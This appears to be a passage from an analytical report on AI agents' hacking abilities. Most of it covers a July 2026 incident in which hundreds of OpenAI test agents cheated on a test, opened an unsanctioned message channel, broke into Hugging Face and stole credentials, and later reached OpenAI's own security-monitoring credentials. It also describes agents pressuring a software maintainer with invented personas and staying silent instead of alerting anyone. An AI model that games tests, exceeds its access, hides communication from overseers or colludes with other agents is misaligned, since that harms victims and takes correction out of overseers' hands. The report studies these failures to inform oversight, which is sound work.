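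Some tests do include defences. Liu and colleagues put security software and honeypots, which are decoy machines that reveal an intruder, into some of their networks. The agents changed their attack programs to get past the security software, but they triggered honeypots and left other warning signs. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but on tasks that required evading detection it succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion may therefore be improving more slowly than other skills, a difference that matters more to spies than to ARTEX users.

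The ranges also make agents look more capable by including little unfamiliar equipment. RangeBench uses published flaws, which the models may have encountered in training. Cooling Tower is the closest to a physical target, but an agent that completes seven steps in one simulated plant has not shown that it understands the physical process in a real one. AISI's work on token limits gives a reason to expect slower progress there. Extra computing power seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and may help less when feedback is missing, delayed or unclear.

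Unfamiliar software is less of an obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model, using up to 64 helper agents, looked for unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", or the helper agents and long running time may explain the different results.

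None of these tests measures whether agents can time attacks across many victims. Eight complete runs out of ten are eight separate takeovers of the same network, and no agent has to wait for an agent in another network or act at the same moment as one. The tests therefore leave open whether agents would be good or bad at this. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is better evidence about coordination among hundreds of agents.

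The ranges also don't test whether an agent can keep control of a system after taking it over. The Last Ones ends when the agent has taken over the network, which is roughly the point at which Maersk's staff began disconnecting their own network. In the ranges, no owner reinstalls the servers, changes the passwords or runs the plant by hand, so treating a completed range as proof of control assumes that people would do nothing afterwards.

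Other limits of these tests may make agents look less capable than they are. A determined attacker could use more than 100 million tokens or more than an hour on a valuable target, add a better harness and combine several models. A closed range also has no people for an agent to deceive. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in July, with seven models, in which AISI deliberately left the internet connected. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. One tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to put pressure on its maintainer, who refused the code. Other agents later found and used accounts it had left behind. Some instructions had wrongly led agents to believe the range had no permitted solution, but this doesn't explain every case.

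Agents may also reach a test's goal in a way the designers did not intend. AISI reported on 21 July that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. In one OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra received a description of a known browser flaw but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw from the following year and used it to run its own code. OpenAI warns that such recall may inflate the model's score, but an attacker could use the second flaw in the same way against a target that still had it.

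## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: hundreds of AI agents organising themselves

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents separately, but they found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do either, so this was an accidental test of something the ranges leave out.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages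 and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning.

### An impossible test and a message board

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI gave each one a program with a known flaw, and the agent had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Tens of thousands of agents ran at once, some for several days. OpenAI meant to keep them apart from one another and from the internet. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that normally block hacking.

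Many of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) have never been solved by any of its models. These 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

All the agents could download software from a shared store, and some noticed traces of other agents there. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for ideas in the store. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

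The agents' ability to coordinate was partly a trained skill, as it is in *AI 2027*. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents through an official tool. Since May, agents in training had also been leaving one another notes in places not meant for messages, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced this habit, although it had not intended this. On 6 July it replaced the store, which erased the old messages, but agents were communicating again within a day of the tests restarting.

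### From cheating on a test to breaking into a company

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the right answer to any task. But they had read a published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how each agent had got its answer, so they spent days on projects to fool this check. OpenAI was not using such a check, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score by simply submitting what they had.

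The attack on Hugging Face grew out of those projects, as agents looked there for information about how the scorer worked. On the morning of 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data. After another agent repeated this and posted the method, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack.

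At about 4 p.m. Universal Time on 11 July, an agent called JAN183411 ran a command of its own on a Hugging Face server. Agents then ran code on 41 of the servers that process the company's datasets. They used a small command-and-control program that collected new instructions every five seconds and sent back the results. According to OpenAI, they took under 13 hours to go from controlling part of one server to having administrator access to several groups of machines. They copied four private code repositories, some private datasets and the keys to other services, including the company's internal messaging. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

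Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions, most of which had failed. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's investigation, noticed that the agents had sent every destructive command to the company's cloud services as a simulation, which shows what a command would do without carrying it out. The agents were stealing information, the least demanding of the four aims. They also ran their own programs on Hugging Face's machines, so they could probably have done serious damage if they had tried.

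The 41 servers all did much the same job of running the agents' program and reporting back. The agents coordinated with one another, but they did not need the captured machines to do different jobs. The attack is therefore much better evidence about how AI attackers organise themselves than about coordinated control of many computers.

### How the agents divided the work

On the morning of 9 July a new agent, PHASEONE-big, found the board. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects and let it take over. PHASEONE-big noted that there were "too many duplicate efforts", decided to delegate, and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. At first it sent about 20 per cent of all assignments on the board, but its share had fallen to about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other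 agents were coordinating the attack on Hugging Face.

Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received orders that led back to PHASEONE-big. Because the sample was small, the true share could be about 15 to 50 per cent, and some of those agents may not have carried out their orders. But even 15 per cent of 1,200 agents would be 180, far more than one person could direct individually.

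During the attack, agents specialised in different parts of the work, which they called "lanes". JAN183411 and an agent named LILY assigned other agents to lanes, but most messages were not orders. The table shows how the investigators sorted the entries from 7 to 13 July that they could classify, counting each file once.

| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
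| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as assignments and vetoes | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

Only about one entry in twenty counts as coordination. The true share is higher, because the investigators sorted entries by their opening words, and PHASEONE-big phrased at least one assignment as a reply, which counts as information. But the agents' stated reasons for joining the attack also suggest that coordination played a limited part. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, the investigators found that 97 were interested in the scorer and only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour.

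Most agents seem to have joined because they read the same news and had the same goal. This is an easy way to coordinate when any agent's discovery can help all the others. It would work less well for a plan in which each agent had to do a different task at a set time, even if it could not see what the task was for.

The agents did develop rules for such cases. An agent could claim a shared resource as its "owner", post HOLD to ask others to wait, or post VETO to block a plan. In one project, only an agent known as B was allowed to change a shared file. The file disappeared and B stopped answering. A teammate, D, had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

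They also improved the board. By the evening of 9 July its main list of entries had grown to 14 megabytes, which made replies hard to find. One agent created a mailbox for messages addressed to it, but no agent used the mailbox. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and exchanged messages with others working on the same task. Other agents copied this second system, which no person had designed or approved, and one mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

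There is also evidence of the division of labour outside OpenAI's records. HiddenLayer, a security company, retrieved 510 files from two public repositories that the agents had used to share material. The files included dozens of families of tools and four different command-and-control programs. The agents clearly worked on many things in parallel. They may also have duplicated work, since the four programs had the same purpose, although some may have replaced versions that failed.

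### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could help the group but only harm the agent that ran them. The scorer ran after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped working, so no agent could watch its own answer being scored. An agent called 49903 suggested leaving behind a small program that would report to the board when the scorer ran. A faulty program might make the agent that left it fail its task, and even a working one wouldn't help that agent, which would no longer be running to read the report.

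Several agents tried it anyway. The early attempts produced false alarms, for which agents apologised, and then a few real but uninformative signals. PHASEONE-big later revived the project and appointed agents to recruit others that were about to run out of budget. One recruit, URI23816B, received suggestions and files from a dozen or more agents. After it submitted its answer, its program sent the board the start of the command that ran the scorer. No agent could have learned this about its own submission in time to use it.

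Agents took similar risks to see whether they could make their test programs restart. They had prepared easier versions of the programs and hoped a restart would load them. If an experiment failed, the agent that volunteered for it would lose its original program and almost certainly fail the task. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent, 53927, agreed to try to force a restart and promised to report the result, but never did. Within about ten minutes, others decided that the loss was probably permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

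The argument from many fast copies depends on the premise that copies of an AI would work for a common goal, and these cases support it. Human volunteers for such experiments would be much harder to find. But many of the agents that volunteered thought they had little to lose. One had already seen the calculated answer to its task and believed the scorer would reject it whatever it did next. Another, with a very large remaining budget, hesitated to end its run early, but agreed after others pressed it, because its own chances might already be "near zero". Agent 49903, which had proposed the reporting programs, removed its own program a few minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its score too high.

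Better evidence of a common goal is that no agent reported the attack. Many agents wrote that it was outside their task or ethically doubtful, and at least one refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

### Ignored holds and false identities

The rules for coordination often failed. One agent observed that many others were violating a HOLD and had probably overloaded the job queue by doing so. Another announced a high-stakes plan, gave the other agents on the board about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none answered. Agents saw messages only when they checked the board, so their silence did not mean they agreed.

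In a third case, an agent found that somebody had changed shared files it had asked others to leave alone, so its next job would have run the wrong program. It wrote that whoever did this was either reckless or malicious, and decided to change the files back and post a VETO.

Any agent could post under any name, which also caused problems. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action the other had not ordered. Within about an hour, agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, so that others could check that two messages came from the same author. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. The fix was quick and competent, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, and even a valid signature doesn't show that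 an order is sensible.

OpenAI concludes that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks are constrained by human attackers' limited attention and coordination. The attack strongly supports the part about attention. If 500 agents worked from noon on 11 July until half past one the next morning, they put in 6,750 hours, more than three years of one person's working time. GTG-1002's operators had to approve each break-in, but no person approved anything in this attack. Operational bandwidth did not limit the attack, although the agents had only one main victim and most of their actions failed.

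The part about coordination is less convincing. The agents could communicate much faster than people, but they still missed messages, duplicated work and acted before others could object. They could tolerate these mistakes because a failed attempt to steal a file rarely spoiled another agent's attempt. Agents trying to shut down thirty power stations at the same minute could tolerate far fewer. There is one sign that agents might learn to coordinate their timing. According to OpenAI's timeline, some agents had an attack on the software store ready early on 13 July but held it back until they received a signal from others, and agents used it more than five hours later.

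### What the agents understood

The agents understood Hugging Face's computers well enough to move through them quickly. They had not prepared for this victim, but they could read its code and settings, and they usually found out at once whether a password or command worked. Hundreds of agents could use whatever one of them got to work, and a mistake delayed only the agent that made it, by a few minutes. Under these conditions, the need for situational understanding was only a minor obstacle.

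They did much worse when the answer came late or not at all. The clearest example is their belief about the scorer. PHASEONE10841 passed it on to PHASEONE-big as a fact, new agents learned it from the board, and agents warned one another not to look at the calculated answers in case the scorer detected it. The belief was reasonable, since the test's instructions also ruled out other methods. But hundreds of agents organised several days of work around it without confirming it. They would have discovered the mistake if an agent had submitted a calculated answer and the passing result had been posted on the board. PHASEONE-big asked recruits to find out whether the scorer had passed them. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which one succeeded, though they could not establish how the last attempt ended.

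The agents' attempts to explain and predict restarts show how they handled errors they could check. Their simulated computers sometimes crashed and restarted, and at first some agents blamed a shortage of memory. Others reported restarts without any shortage, and the idea lost support. After a wave of restarts on 9 July, one agent announced that the restarts followed a schedule and told a team to be ready for the next one at 20:20. That prediction failed, and other agents quickly said so.

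PHASEONE-big then put one agent in charge of the question, but it made little progress, and two large waves around midnight on 10 July surprised the agents. Another agent used the interval between those waves to predict a third. It persuaded others to hurry, including URI23816B, which was preparing the most promising test of the scorer. No wave came at the predicted time. Finally, an agent built an automatic system to record exactly when restarts happened, which was more sensible than guessing from two examples.

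The agents therefore spread mistakes as well as discoveries. They quickly dropped false beliefs that events contradicted but kept the others, which would be a serious weakness in an unfamiliar factory, where feedback is scarce.

OpenAI writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives, which overstates their success. They obtained private data from Hugging Face, including a 731-megabyte file related to a similar hacking test. But they broke into the company to find a general way to deceive the scorer, which they did not need, and the investigators found no sign that they had one by 13 July.

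### How far to trust the account

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced over a thousand pages. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data for some time, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

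Of 100 randomly chosen messages, the analysis traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six more to a likely author, so it is well established that many agents wrote to one another. Hugging Face's own logs and the files HiddenLayer found confirm that the attack was large and varied. It is harder to know how much a particular order changed what its recipient did, or which agents really led the attack, because these judgements depend on the AI's reading of long transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contain false entries made by agents, although the ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

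OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. OpenAI did not pay them, though it supplied free computing for the analysis. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw, so OpenAI evidently did not ask for the attack. The full wording could help explain why so few agents held back.

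### Why the attack faded

At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. They probably had not run out of budget, because none had written about an approaching end. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the test killed the agents' runs, but they do not know what. The shutdown was apparently not a response to the attack, which OpenAI had not yet discovered.

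noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions on each day, based on Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). There were 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. The loss of so many agents must explain much of this fall. It is harder to say how much the loss of the coordinators mattered, because ordinary participants disappeared at the same time.

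The remaining agents continued the attack. On the afternoon of 12 July they collected more credentials from servers in four regions. That night they connected a machine of their choosing to Hugging Face's private network, and soon after midnight they copied the source code of several internal projects. They could continue without the old leaders because the board still held the stolen keys, tools and notes. New coordinators also appeared. The agent that introduced signed messages on 13 July was directing others that day. Removing the leaders of such a group may therefore be less effective than removing its shared records.

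The agents had also begun to lose interest, because they had found nothing at Hugging Face that would help them deceive the scorer. PHASEONE-big had sent some agents to check whether Hugging Face's machines ran the programs the agents were supposed to attack in the test, which would have let them substitute easier ones. They found no connection, and PHASEONE-big then seems to have given up on the attack, unless its run simply ended.

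On 13 July Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and shut the agents out. It also rebuilt the compromised servers. One agent reported on the board that a key no longer worked and that it could not continue in its lane. Another received an error message, decided that the service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover. It did not realise that people had noticed the intrusion and were responding.

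Hugging Face also used AI to defend itself. An AI system that sorts security alerts helped detect the attack, and AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that Hugging Face says would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing the attackers' commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. AI can therefore raise defenders' operational bandwidth too, although the intruders still had most of a weekend inside the company's systems.

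### Computers that somebody else could switch off

The agents' models ran on OpenAI's computers, and the Hugging Face servers that the agents captured only carried out their commands. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators describe any attempt to move a model elsewhere. When their runs ended on 12 July, the agents could not use their administrator access at Hugging Face to keep themselves going. The main difference from the botnet in *Memetic Judo #2* is that the botnet's hacked machines also run the AI.

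The agents depended heavily on people to supply electricity, maintain the servers and pay for the test. They did not have to persuade or threaten anyone, because OpenAI thought it was running an ordinary evaluation. This is evidence for the reply that people will provide whatever the agents lack, but only while those people do not know what they are supporting.

OpenAI took a long time to find out that its agents were involved. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier group of agents communicating through the software store, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the store and shut the store down. It resumed hacking tests two days later. After Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI wrote to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face about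 stolen credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked some of them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

By then the agents had gone further inside OpenAI. On 19 July agents using a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. Others broke into the cloud system around the store and read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring. This was potentially more serious than the attack on Hugging Face, because an AI that controls the computers it runs on might be able to prevent people from switching it off. There is no sign that the agents tried to prevent this. Their activity set off an alert at about noon, and OpenAI began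 stopping the tests five and a half hours later.

In the first hours of 20 July, staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use and training of the research model that led the attack. The agents had been communicating and breaking into systems for eleven days before anyone stopped them, but once OpenAI's staff knew what was happening, they could shut the agents down without the agents' cooperation.

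The attack provides little evidence about whether agents could get people to knowingly work for them. Some agents asked for access to restricted datasets on Hugging Face, and a few received it. Another had gained access to somebody's email and considered writing to a researcher to request a dataset. It asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the message because it would be social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first agent obeyed, even though both were taking part in a project that involved stolen passwords and hacked servers.
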